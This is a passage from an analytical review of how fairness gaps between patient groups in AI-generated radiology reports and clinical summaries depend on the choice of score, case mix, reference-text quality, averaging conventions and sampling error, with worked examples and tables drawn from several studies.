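RadGraph-F1 shows the largest relative age gap on MIMIC-CXR and the smallest on PadChest. The two clinical scores show roughly the same gap on MIMIC-CXR, but on PadChest one shows a gap three times as large as the other. How two scores compare on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to how they compare on another.

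Even two versions of the same score can differ a lot. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, the race gap on MIMIC-CXR was 8.03 on BLEU-1 (44% of the average) but 0.06 on BLEU-4 (3%). The model's average BLEU-4 was only 1.82 because it rarely reproduced four-word sequences from the radiologists' reports, so BLEU-4 was unlikely to show a difference between the groups.

### Remedies that help on one score and hurt on another

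FairLLaVA, the method that Bhosale and colleagues propose, tries to stop a model from using demographic information. While the model learns to write reports, a small classifier learns to predict each patient's race, age band and sex from the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The training then penalises internal states that make this prediction easy. For a batch of $B$ patients, the penalty is

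$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_j),$$

where $a_i$ is patient $i$'s demographic label, $h_i$ is the model's internal state for that patient, and $\phi$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. The first term is high if the classifier can read a patient's label from that patient's own state. The second is what it would achieve with some other patient's state. If the states carry no demographic information, the two terms are about equal and the penalty is close to zero.

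Each attribute has its own penalty, and the developer chooses its weight. Bhosale and colleagues used weights of 0.2 for race, 0.6 for age and 0.1 for sex, to roughly match the relative sizes of LLaVA-Rad's gaps. Those proportions fit the gaps on RadGraph-F1, but matching the gaps on BLEU-1 would have given race the largest weight. The choice of score can therefore affect how a model is corrected as well as how the correction is judged.

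The FairLLaVA paper compares its method with two older remedies, reweighting and resampling. Resampling shows the model more examples from small groups and fewer from large ones. The table gives the race gap on MIMIC-CXR for all three remedies and for LLaVA-Rad, the model without a remedy.

| Score | LLaVA-Rad | Reweighting | Resampling | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 gap | 6.22 | 11.87 | 3.22 | 1.61 |
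| BLEU-4 gap | 6.20 | 3.44 | 4.90 | 0.61 |
| RadGraph-F1 gap | 6.20 | 5.27 | 7.66 | 3.50 |
| GREEN gap | 8.02 | 5.50 | 15.25 | 9.97 |
| *Average GREEN score* | 35.82 | 24.38 | 34.61 | 34.32 |

Every remedy widened the race gap on at least one score. FairLLaVA cut the gap by about three quarters on BLEU-1 but increased it by a quarter on GREEN. Reweighting nearly doubled the gap on BLEU-1 but reduced it by almost a third on GREEN. Resampling roughly halved it on BLEU-1 but almost doubled it on GREEN.

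Scores of the same kind can also disagree. Reweighting moved BLEU-1 and BLEU-4, both word-overlap scores, in opposite directions, and FairLLaVA did the same to RadGraph-F1 and GREEN, both clinical scores. A researcher who reported one word-overlap score and one clinical score could still pick a pair that made either method look successful.

FairLLaVA's average GREEN score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 11 for reweighting, so levelling down is a less likely explanation for FairLLaVA's mixed results.

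With five racial groups, the race gap may be between different pairs of groups on different metrics, and before and after retraining. For example, the worst-served group might be Asian patients on BLEU-1 and Hispanic patients on GREEN, and retraining could change either.

The result also depends on whether the groups are otherwise similar. Age, race and sex are correlated in MIMIC-CXR, so a race gap can partly be an age gap. Bhosale and colleagues therefore recalculated the race gaps among patients of the same age band and sex. In this comparison, FairLLaVA reduced the race gap in GREEN from 6.30 to 4.78 instead of raising it. The gap between matched pairs of patients also fell slightly. This suggests that the apparent harm on GREEN may come from the mix of ages in each racial group. However, some of the comparisons must rest on very few patients, since the 77 reports on Asian patients, for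 example, are split among six combinations of age and sex.

The scores agree more about age. All three remedies narrowed the age gap on all four scores, though by different amounts. FairLLaVA reduced it by 84% on BLEU-1, 72% on RadGraph-F1 and 27% on GREEN. On PadChest, FairLLaVA narrowed all eight gaps that Bhosale and colleagues measured by age and sex, but the largest, the GREEN gap by age, fell only from 31.52 to 30.53.

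Chen and colleagues report a remedy that worked on nearly every score they used. During training, their method updates the model only on the hardest cases in each batch. A case is hard if the model gives the words of the reference text a low probability, or if it ranks a worse candidate text above a better one, as judged by ROUGE and CheXpert scores. The method reduced their disparity measure, MFD, by 35% on average, and average quality typically changed by less than 2%.

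They suggest that the framework would also improve fairness on other scores. It may, but their test cannot show this because they used ROUGE and CheXpert for both training and evaluation. FairLLaVA's results on GREEN are a reason to check a remedy on a score that was not used to design it.

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the gap between men and women by adding male cases until the numbers were equal, but the gap persisted. This is weak evidence against resampling because men already made up 49% of the data, so the method could change very little.

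### Black patients in the two MIMIC-CXR studies

Bhosale and colleagues found that reports for Black patients almost always had the highest BLEU-4 and GREEN scores of any racial group, and that reports for White patients never did. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that reports for Black patients scored higher than those for White patients on ROUGE but usually lower on CheXpert.

Word-overlap scores favour Black patients in both studies. The studies conflict only on clinical content, which one measured with GREEN and the other with CheXpert. The number of groups compared does not explain the conflict, because if Black patients had the highest score of five groups, they also scored higher than White patients.

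These two scores may disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the reference text reports an effusion, no pneumothorax and a normal heart, and the generated text gets the last two right but omits the effusion. GREEN counts two matches and one significant error, for a score of 0.67. CheXpert F1 is zero if the effusion is the only positive finding it counts. A model that described normal anatomy better for Black patients and disease better for White patients could produce both results.

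The models also differ. LLaVA-Rad and most of the other systems that Bhosale and colleagues tested are much larger than R2Gen and BART and were trained on far more data, so they may make different mistakes.

The studies also used different texts and patients. Bhosale and colleagues used reports that GPT-4 had divided into sections and left out those that mentioned an earlier visit. Their test patients were also very ill. The CheXpert tool found a pleural effusion in 82% of the reference texts for Black patients and 78% of those for White patients. Chen and colleagues instead sampled one X-ray and report per patient.

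Bhosale and colleagues made one direct comparison, using CheXpert F1 and the same groups as the earlier study. The equity-scaled scores by race were 69.21 for FairLLaVA and 24.06 for the older method. FairLLaVA is clearly more accurate, but these figures don't show which group it serves better. They may also reveal little about the size of the gap between groups. FairLLaVA's scores for race, age and sex are almost identical (69.21, 68.70 and 69.38), as one would expect if the gaps were entered into the formula as fractions and barely affected the result.

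The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the score, the model or the test set is responsible. Publishing CheXpert F1 by race for LLaVA-Rad's reports would be an easy way to find out more, since GREEN scores by race already exist for them. If reports for White patients had higher CheXpert F1, the choice of score would be the likely cause.

### The same score on two tasks

FMBench (2024), an older benchmark, shows that changing the task can reverse the direction of a gap even when the same score is used. Wu and colleagues had eight models write a report on each of 10,000 eye images and answer three questions about each image, on the diagnosis, the tests or treatment, and the patient's medical condition. Llama 3.1, a general language model, had written the questions and correct answers from the clinical reports.

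The best model depended on whether answers were scored by word overlap or by GREEN. In question answering, LLaVA-Med, a model trained on biomedical data, led on all nine word-overlap scores. Its BLEU-1 was 0.277, compared with 0.210 for MiniCPM-V 2.6, a general model with no special medical training. But on GREEN, MiniCPM scored about 0.34 and LLaVA-Med about 0.27. Wu and colleagues concluded that medical models often imitate medical style without understanding the content.

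In report writing, LLaVA-Med again led on most word-overlap scores, but this time it also scored slightly higher than MiniCPM on GREEN. InternVL2 had the best GREEN score, at about 0.11. The study reports word overlap only as an average over all patients, so it cannot show whether word overlap and GREEN favour different patient groups.

The paper gives GREEN scores by group for both tasks. The table shows the three general models for which the order of the racial groups reversed completely.

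| Model and task | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, answering questions | 0.319 | 0.291 | 0.286 |
| InternVL2, writing reports | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| InternVL1.5, answering questions | 0.283 | 0.260 | 0.251 |
| InternVL1.5, writing reports | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| MiniCPM, answering questions | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.332 |
| MiniCPM, writing reports | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.066 |

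Asian patients had the highest question-answering score with seven of the eight models and the lowest report-writing score with seven of the eight, although both tasks used the same images and patients. InternVL2 also did better for English speakers than for Spanish speakers when it answered questions (0.290 vs. 0.261) but worse when it wrote reports (0.110 vs. 0.161). A hospital therefore cannot assume that a fairness result for one task applies to another, even with the same model.

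The clinical significance of these numbers is less certain. Wu and colleagues used GREEN, a score designed for radiology, on eye reports and short answers. Its judge model may misjudge which errors matter in eye reports. A short answer with a single finding can only score 0 or 1, whereas a report can get partial credit. The report-writing scores are also so low that no group received a useful report. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored between 0.005 and 0.011 for the three racial groups. FMBench is good evidence that group rankings can be unstable, but not that Asian patients get worse eye reports from today's models.

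### Newer models

Some 2026 studies use newer models but do not repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, on chest X-ray reports from several hospitals. Half of the training reports were about men for the first version, 67% were about men for the second, and 67% were about women for the third.

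BERTScore stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 for all of them, and RaTEScore, a clinical score, between 0.54 and 0.57. A measure of word associations changed much more. For each word $w$, Parikh and colleagues calculate

$$s(w) = \log \frac{p_F(w)}{p_M(w)},$$

where $p_F$ and $p_M$ are the word's frequencies in reports on women and on men. They do this for the reference texts and for the generated texts, divide the difference between the two values by its standard error, square the result, and average over all words, with common words counting for more. The average is high if the model has changed which words go with which sex.

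They then calculate this average separately for words that radiologists use more for women and words they use more for men, and subtract the men's average from the women's. The result was −0.05 for the balanced model, +0.79 for the mostly male one and −0.94 for the mostly female one. In the two unbalanced models, the associations shifted more for the sex that was less common in the training data.

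The BERTScore and RaTEScore figures are averages over both sexes, so the apparent disagreement in size may not be a real one. If a model improved for men and got worse for women by the same amount, the average would not change. The result shows that an overall score can hide a change that affects one sex more, but we can't tell from it whether the BERTScore gap between the sexes would also have hidden that change.

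Parikh and colleagues also found that a model's scores depend on how it chooses its words. When it always picked the most probable next word, it produced only about six different reports for 2,000 patients, yet its BERTScore was 0.78. With some randomness, 97% of the reports were unique, but BERTScore fell to 0.73.

The fairness measures disagreed about whether the model was fairer with or without randomness. Without randomness, 32 words lost their link to one sex, including "mastectomy", which radiologists write mostly about women. With randomness, only 4 words lost their link, but 45 gained one that the radiologists' reports lacked. The average shift in associations was 2.49 without randomness and 33.81 with it. By that average, the model is fairer without randomness, but this seems wrong because it then writes almost the same report for everyone.

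*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a study of question answering, reports several measures by sex for more recent models. Gemma-4-26B's accuracy is about 70% for women and 67% for men, while Qwen3-VL's is 61.7% for women and 61.4% for men. The work on UniRG-CXR found no significant gaps on the one score it used. Neither study tests whether word-overlap and clinical scores favour opposite groups in current systems.

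### Summaries and visit notes

Outside imaging, scores sometimes agree. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had three models summarise the studies behind 44 systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. Fourteen of the reviews were about adults, 15 about children and 15 about older adults. The published abstracts served as reference texts.

Besides BLEU and BERTScore, Aghaebe and colleagues used their own score, which rises when a summary keeps the reference text's age details and falls when it invents others. Summaries about adults under 60 kept the fewest age details. The new score correlated very strongly with BLEU (0.97) and BERTScore (0.92). The scores agreed much more closely than in the X-ray studies, but part of that agreement may arise because a better model scores higher on everything. The groups also differ from those in the X-ray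 studies, because they are the people the research is about rather than patients who receive the text.

*HALF* (2025), a general benchmark whose summarisation test includes no clinical texts, found less agreement. Claude 4 did best on a measure of gendered wording but poorly on a measure that penalises invented demographic details. A small Llama model did best on the second measure.

Studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note, have mostly looked at other questions. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference by patients' age, background or education, but lower summary quality when patients switched between languages. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in simple consultations, so they would miss this problem. None of this work compares patient groups on two text scores, and no study of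 discharge summaries seems to do so either.

The choice of reference text could matter even more for visit notes than for X-ray reports. In simulated English and Spanish consultations, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. Such a note would look accurate if researchers compared it with the interpreter's English, but the mistake would count against it if they used the patient's Spanish instead, and a gap between English and Spanish speakers could then appear.

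## Why one model can favour opposite groups on two scores

A model that interprets every patient's X-ray equally well can still score higher for one group on a clinical metric and higher for the other on word overlap. This can happen if one group is sicker and radiologists write longer reports about its patients.

### Equal skill, opposite gaps

Suppose a model mentions a finding for 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly mentions it for 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). Both rates are the same in groups A and B, but half of group A has the finding, compared with a fifth of group B. Radiologists have more to describe in group A, so they write 80 words per patient there and 50 in group B. The model always writes 50 words, 30 of which match the radiologist's reference text.

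| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly mentioned | 40 | 16 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 |
| Wrongly mentioned | 5 | 8 |
| **F1** | **0.84** | **0.73** |
| Matching words / words in the reference text | 30/80 | 30/50 |
| **ROUGE-1 recall** | **0.375** | **0.60** |

Group A scores 0.11 higher than group B on F1 but 0.225 lower on ROUGE-1 recall. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 also favours group B, at 0.60 compared with 0.46 for group A.

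The effect of prevalence is easier to see if we write F1 in terms of the sensitivity $s$, the false positive rate $f$ and the prevalence $p$:

$$F1 = \frac{2s}{1 + s + f\,\dfrac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The last term in the denominator is the number of false mentions per patient with the finding, which is 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B. At a prevalence of 5%, it would be 1.9, and F1 would drop to 0.43. A model that made no false mentions would score 0.89 at any prevalence.

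Recall is 0.80 in both groups, so the gap in F1 comes entirely from precision, which is 0.89 in group A and 0.67 in group B. Researchers can check for a gap in recall, which would suggest a cause other than prevalence.

The model has a better F1 score for group A, even though it makes 15 errors per 100 patients in that group and 12 in group B. It misses 2.5 times as many findings in group A because more patients there have findings.

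The model leaves out more of what the radiologists wrote about group A. This suggests less skill in that group if the extra 30 words contain diagnoses, but not if they describe the position of a tube in more detail than anyone needs. ROUGE counts both kinds of word in the same way. It also limits the recall a short text can get. A 50-word text can match at most 50 of 80 words, so the model would need to match 48 of its 50 words to get a recall of 0.60 in group A.

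The clinical half of this example is a case of label shift, meaning that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same on the X-ray in both. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that under label shift, any model that does not take group into account has the same error rates in both groups, however good or bad the model is. Scores that depend on prevalence can still differ. They studied yes/no predictions under several kinds of difference between groups, and even the best possible model did not guarantee equal average performance under any of them. More data or a better model would therefore not necessarily remove the gap.

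### How much this explains in real reports

Chen and colleagues offer much the same explanation for their results on MIMIC-CXR. ROUGE scores were lower for longer reference texts (correlation −0.21), and CheXpert scores were higher for patients with more positive findings (correlation 0.26). Patients aged 65 and over had slightly longer reference texts than younger patients (62.89 words against 60.23) and slightly more findings (5.13 against 5.01). Both differences fit the older patients' lower ROUGE scores and higher CheXpert scores.

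The differences are very small, though. Squaring the correlations shows that length accounts for about 4% of the variance in ROUGE, and the number of findings for about 7% of the variance in CheXpert scores. A weak correlation could still produce a large gap if the groups differed greatly in length, but they don't. If $r$ is the correlation, $\Delta L$ the difference in average length and $\sigma_L$ the standard deviation of length, the gap to expect from length alone is

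$$\frac{\text{expected gap}}{\text{standard deviation of ROUGE}} = r\,\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma_L}.$$

If reference text lengths have a standard deviation of 25 words, which is only a guess, length would lower older patients' ROUGE by about 0.02 standard deviations (−0.21 × 2.66/25 ≈ −0.02).

The number of findings doesn't explain the gap any better. With 14 possible labels, averages of 5.13 and 5.01 findings correspond to average prevalences of 36.6% and 35.8%. The equally skilled model from the example would have an F1 of 0.811 at the higher prevalence and 0.808 at the lower one. So the explanation fits the direction of the age gap but probably accounts for little of its size, unless these averages hide larger differences in which findings the patients have.

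This explanation fits the race results less well. Chen and colleagues report that Black patients were 7% more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with pneumonia. That difference alone should raise Black patients' CheXpert scores, but their scores were usually lower. White patients may have had more of other findings, which would then have to account for the gap.

Sex is a useful comparison because case mix seems to differ less between men and women than between age or racial groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that men and women had similar rates of disease in a collection of Stanford chest X-rays that is also called CheXpert. Lung opacity, for example, appeared in 49.5% of both. Prevalence was higher in older patients and varied considerably by race. If men and women also have similar rates of disease in Boston, prevalence can't explain why women did better than men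 on both kinds of score.

Chen and colleagues also mention the number of training cases. Their figures for age are hard to interpret because, in the preprint's table, older patients have the larger count (55,902 against 46,336) but the smaller percentage. Results from Bhosale and colleagues suggest that group size is a poor guide to scores anyway. Patients over 65 were by far the largest age group in the PadChest training data, but they did not have the highest GREEN or BLEU-4 score with any of the models compared.

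### Models that are not equally skilled

The example assumed equal error rates, which real image models often don't have. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. They measured how well each model ranked images, meaning how often an image with a finding scored higher than one without it. They also measured error rates using the same cut-off for every patient.

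No model had a statistically significant difference between racial groups in ranking, but 107 had one in the false positive rate. In the median model, the group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 images without the finding than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, 54 of the 117 models had a significant difference, and the median was 6. (The ranking test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is not proof that the models ranked images equally well for everyone.)

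A 12-point difference in false positive rate has a large effect on F1. Suppose two groups both have a prevalence of 20% and a sensitivity of 0.8, but false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.22. Their F1 scores would be 0.73 and 0.60. None of this gap comes from case mix, and it is slightly larger than the one prevalence produced in the first example.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model detected an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the space around it), pleural effusion and lung opacity at least as well as the radiologists, but its rate of missed findings differed more between groups than theirs did. Because the radiologists looked at the same images, this is evidence that harder images alone don't explain such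 gaps.

On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly labelled women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. Groups with more of these errors tended to have fewer false positives, in which the model labelled a healthy patient as diseased. The model seems to have labelled patients as diseased more readily in some groups than in others, which fits Lotfinia and colleagues' finding that groups differ at the cut-off rather than in ranking.

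A model can behave this way without any fault in its training. Pfohl and colleagues note that under label shift, error rates stay equal only if the model doesn't use group membership. A model that recognises a group with more disease can make fewer errors overall by diagnosing disease more readily in that group, which raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate there. Image models can do this without being told a patient's race. Yang and colleagues could predict race from CheXzero's internal features much better than chance, while the radiologists did only slightly better than chance.

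All of this evidence comes from classifiers. Similar differences seem likely in models that write reports, because these models also either mention a faint shadow or leave it out.

### Omissions in the reference text

A score can also be wrong because radiologists' reports are worse for one group. Suppose each group has 100 patients, 50 of whom have a finding, and the model's rates are the same as before. Radiologists mention all 50 findings in group A but only 40 in group B.

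If the model is equally good for both groups, it will mention 8 of the 10 findings that the radiologists forgot. The score counts these 8 correct statements as false positives. But a model trained on such reports might learn to leave out the same findings as the radiologists. The table compares the two possibilities.

| | F1 against the reference text | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.84 | 0.84 |
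| Group B, model equally skilled | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Group B, model copies the omissions | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The fair model appears unfair. The other model appears almost perfectly fair, although it is unfair and misses 18 of group B's 50 findings. The scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. That would take a second reading of the images by someone who had not seen the original reports.

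There is little evidence that radiologists omit more for some groups than for others, but clinicians do leave imaging findings out of patients' charts. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a study of large fibroids in pregnancy, in which diagnosis codes and problem lists identified 374 patients and a search of the text identified 1,000. Of the 626 patients found only by the text search, 595 had late, missing or incomplete documentation. The radiologists had seen these fibroids, so the gaps matter most for summaries of whole patient records.

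There is better evidence that wording differs between groups. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, a study of 1.8 million critical care records, found significant differences by ethnicity after controlling for the patient's sex and diagnosis. For example, words for body parts made up 1.97% of the text about Asian patients and 1.79% of the text about Black patients. The difference is about one word in 550, so it would hardly affect word overlap in a 60-word report. Differences of this size are more relevant to stereotyped content than to gaps in quality.

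### Scoring tools that misread some groups' reports

Even with perfect reference texts, the tool that reads them may make more mistakes for some groups. The best test of this so far seems to be *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), which compared labels from four tools, including CheXpert and GPT-4, with those of three radiologists. The radiologists labelled 692 MIMIC-CXR reports, balanced by age, sex and race, and 3,665 reports from Indiana University. This goes further than Zhang and colleagues' check of "No Finding" labels.

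CheXpert's labels were 90.2% accurate on the MIMIC-CXR reports and GPT-4's were 91.6% accurate, but error rates differed by age for nearly every tool and dataset. CheXpert and two other tools had their highest error rates, averaging 15.8%, on reports about patients over 80. GPT-4's error rate was highest, at 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80. Older patients' reports probably mention more abnormalities, which creates more opportunities for error, but the errors affect a fairness comparison in the same way whatever their cause.

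Label errors of this size can lower F1 considerably. Suppose generated reports have exactly the correct findings but are worded differently from the reference texts, so the tool makes separate mistakes on each. If 40% of the labels are truly positive and the tool gets 5% of labels wrong, F1 will be 0.88. At an error rate of 15.8%, as for patients over 80, it will be 0.69.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the model scored higher on CheXpert for older patients. The tool's misreadings can't explain this, because they should have lowered the scores for that group. If anything, the model's advantage for older patients was larger than it looked.

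How often the tools err also depends on where the reports come from. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compared CheXpert with CheXbert. For cardiomegaly, their disagreement rate was 39.1% on MIMIC-CXR and 13.7% on reports about American veterans. This difference is between hospital systems rather than patient groups, but it shows that a tool validated on one population may err much more often on another.

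The closest evidence on language models as judges is the result for GPT-4, but it is indirect because GPT-4 labelled single reports instead of comparing two. However, GREEN's judge learned from GPT-4's comparisons, so it could have picked up some of GPT-4's difficulties with older patients' reports.

### Stock phrases and averages

A radiologist may describe thousands of normal chest X-rays with the same few standard sentences, which a model can easily learn. Suppose a model's average ROUGE is 0.80 on normal X-rays and 0.30 on abnormal ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 30% of group A's X-rays and 60% of group B's are normal, the average scores will be 0.45 for group A and 0.60 for group B. Group B scores 0.15 higher only because more of its X-rays are normal, since the model scores the same for both groups on each kind of X-ray. This gap can appear even if all reference texts are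 the same length.

In the extreme case, a model that writes "The lungs are clear" for everyone will get a fairly good ROUGE score in a healthy group and an F1 of zero for disease findings in every group. Nobody seems to have measured how much stock phrases like this contribute to the published gaps.

How researchers average over findings can also reverse a gap. In the next example, a model detects 90% of effusions and 50% of fractures in both groups, and its false positive rate is always 5%. Each group has 200 patients and 120 findings, but group A has more effusions and group B has more fractures.

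| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Effusions: present / found / wrongly mentioned | 100 / 90 / 5 | 60 / 54 / 7 |
| Fractures: present / found / wrongly mentioned | 20 / 10 / 9 | 60 / 30 / 7 |
| F1 for effusions | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| F1 for fractures | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| **Micro F1** (all findings pooled) | **0.85** | **0.77** |
| **Macro F1** (average of the two F1s) | **0.72** | **0.76** |

Micro F1 is higher for group A because most of its findings are of a kind the model detects well. Macro F1 is higher for group B because fractures are less rare there, so false mentions lower the score less. Two researchers scoring the same reports could find opposite gaps and both call their metric "CheXpert F1".

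The choice of average may matter even more with real models, because the performance gap between groups varies by finding. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on 48 findings in PadChest. For 31 of them, the miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45 of them, it differed by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

Averaging F1 over patients instead of pooling the counts creates another problem. When neither the reference text nor the generated text contains a positive finding, F1 is 0/0, and the software has to assign a value. Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B are healthy, with no positive findings, and the model is right about all of them. If its average F1 for the remaining patients is 0.70 in both groups, scoring 0/0 as 0 gives group A 0.56 and group B 0.28, while scoring it as 1 gives them 0.76 and 0.88, which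 reverses the group the model appears to favour.

| Value assigned to a correct normal report | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Left out of the average | 0.70 | 0.70 |

One convention favours group B, another favours group A by a wide margin, and the third shows no gap. Including CheXpert's "No Finding" label avoids the problem because a correct normal report then has one matching positive label.

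### Whether a gap due to case mix is unfair

A gap that comes only from case mix is not unfair by the standard of fair equality of chances, which compares people with the same needs. In the first example, patients in both groups have an 80% chance of a correct mention if they have the finding and a 10% chance of a false one if they don't. A patient who moved from group A to group B with the same disease would get the same quality of report.

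But the case mix can itself result from unequal care. In a study of 326 adults admitted to Mass General with COVID-19 in spring 2020, non-white patients were more likely than white patients to have severe disease on their first chest X-ray, according to the hospital's summary. Greater severity was associated with delays in seeking care, limited English and obesity, according to the medical news site ConsultantLive. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals often give Black patients with pneumonia lower-quality care. An analyst who adjusts for severity accepts these differences as a starting point.

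The objection seems right that the model is not at fault for late arrivals. If it reads severe X-rays equally well for everyone, retraining it to equalise the group scores would not get patients to hospital sooner. The reply is stronger when the model does worse on severe disease. Patients the health system has already served badly then also get the worst reports, even though the adjusted gap is zero. A hospital has good reason to care about that, and the remedy would be to improve the model on severe cases for everyone.

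The unadjusted gap shows which group gets lower-scoring text overall, while the adjusted gap shows whether the model treats similar cases from different groups similarly.

### What adjusting for case mix can settle

One way to adjust is to standardise. Researchers sort the patients into types of case, calculate the group score within each type, and average the results as if both groups had the same mix:

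$$M_A^{\text{std}} = \sum_v P_0(v)\, M_{A,v}.$$

Here $M_{A,v}$ is the average text score of group A's patients with case type $v$, and $P_0(v)$ is the share of that type in the chosen mix. In the first example, the model is correct for 80% of patients with the finding and 90% of patients without it. Overall, it is correct for 85% of group A and 88% of group B. If both groups had a prevalence of 35%, it would be correct for the same share of each, 86.5%.

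Pfohl and colleagues use a related method. They reweight the whole population to match one group's case mix, then compare the score on that reweighted population with the group's own score. Any remaining difference can't be due to the factors they adjusted for.

Choosing those factors is difficult. Adjusting for the findings works if a disease looks the same in both groups and the model ignores group membership. If older patients' X-rays are less clear, even the best possible model will show a gap after this adjustment. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the factors based on what is known about how the data were generated, and reporting the adjusted results alongside the unadjusted ones.

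A gap that disappears after adjustment can still be the developer's fault. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on X-rays taken with the patient standing and 0.50 on X-rays taken in bed, because its training data contained few of the latter. If 60% of group A's images and 20% of group B's were taken in bed, the group scores are 0.58 and 0.66. Adjusting for the type of X-ray removes this gap, but the developer could have narrowed it by training the model on more bedside images. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish gaps caused by poor training from those that would remain with an ideal model.

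When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups only within the same hospital, type of X-ray and age band, the difference in false positive rates was still significant in 88 of 117 models. These factors therefore don't explain most of the differences, but the patients may also have differed in disease severity, which the study did not hold fixed.

For written reports, the nearest equivalent is Bhosale and colleagues' comparison within the same demographic groups. The table shows LLaVA-Rad's gaps with and without the other attributes held fixed.

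| Attribute | RadGraph-F1 gap | Others held fixed | GREEN gap | Others held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.20 | 3.59 | 8.02 | 6.30 |
| Age | 19.97 | 10.38 | 16.91 | 17.28 |
| Sex | 2.23 | 1.17 | 2.29 | 3.54 |

The adjustment removed almost half of each gap on RadGraph-F1. On GREEN, it removed about a fifth of the race gap and slightly widened the age and sex gaps. The estimate of how much of a gap is due to overlap between age, race and sex therefore depends on the score. The smaller comparison groups make the highest and lowest scores more erratic, which may explain why some gaps widened.

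Bhosale and colleagues' analysis of matched pairs, in which both patients have the same CheXpert labels, comes closer to adjusting for disease. For LLaVA-Rad, the GREEN gap between matched men and women was 21.60 points, more than nine times the ordinary gap of 2.29. Matching should normally remove differences, so the increase more likely comes from averaging the absolute difference within each pair, as in the MFD equation, which counts ordinary variation between patients. They interpret a large gap between matched patients as a sign that the model relies on demographic cues, but if they did calculate it this way, a perfectly fair model could have one too.

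The matched patients also may not have had the same diseases. A disease prevalence table in the same supplement lists pneumothorax for 74% of patients under 45 and 78% of Hispanic patients. These figures are implausibly high for a condition that radiologists often mention only to rule it out, so any mention may have been labelled positive. The table's figures for pleural effusion could be inflated in the same way, and if so, they don't show that these patients were unusually ill. If the matching used such labels, it could have paired a patient who had a pneumothorax with one whose report read "no pneumothorax".

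## How much of the disagreement is sampling error

The first step in explaining a gap between group scores is to check that it is real. A test set contains only some of the patients a model will be used for, so a different sample would give different group scores. This sampling error can produce a gap even when the model works equally well for both groups, and it can make two text scores seem to disagree when they don't.

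### The gap to expect by chance

Sampling error typically moves each group's score away from its true value by about one standard error, $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the text scores and $n$ is the number of patients in the group. This makes the group scores differ even for a perfectly fair model, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is above zero. If every group has the same standard error, the expected gap for a fair model is $1.13s$ for two groups, $1.69s$ for three and $2.33s$ for five.

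Attributes with more groups look less fair. Suppose the scores of 2,000 patients have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the patients are split evenly, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.9 points between two groups, and 2.9 points between the highest and lowest of five. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulated six disparity measures, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups, and all six exaggerated the true differences.

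Sampling error is larger for small groups. In Bhosale and colleagues' supplement, the 2,000 MIMIC-CXR test reports include 1,381 on White patients, 427 on Black, 77 on Asian and 51 on Hispanic patients, leaving 64 for "Others". Assuming GREEN scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 0.7 points for White patients and 3.5 for Hispanic patients. The table compares LLaVA-Rad's published gaps with the average gaps expected from a model that performs equally well for every group.

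| Attribute | Group sizes | Expected gap by chance | LLaVA-Rad's GREEN gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,381, 427, 77, 64, 51 | 5.9 | 8.02 |
| Age | 1,014, 899, 87 | 2.7 | 16.91 |
| Sex | 1,104, 896 | 0.9 | 2.29 |

The age gap is far too large to be chance. The race gap could be chance, because a model that served all five racial groups equally would show a gap of 8 points or more in about one test set in five. The sex gap is much smaller than the race gap but is better evidence of a real difference, because it is about two standard errors from zero.

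These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 15 points instead of 25, the expected race gap would be 3.5 points. Word-overlap scores may vary less between patients than GREEN scores do, so a 6-point race gap on BLEU-1 could be real even if an 8-point gap on GREEN is not.

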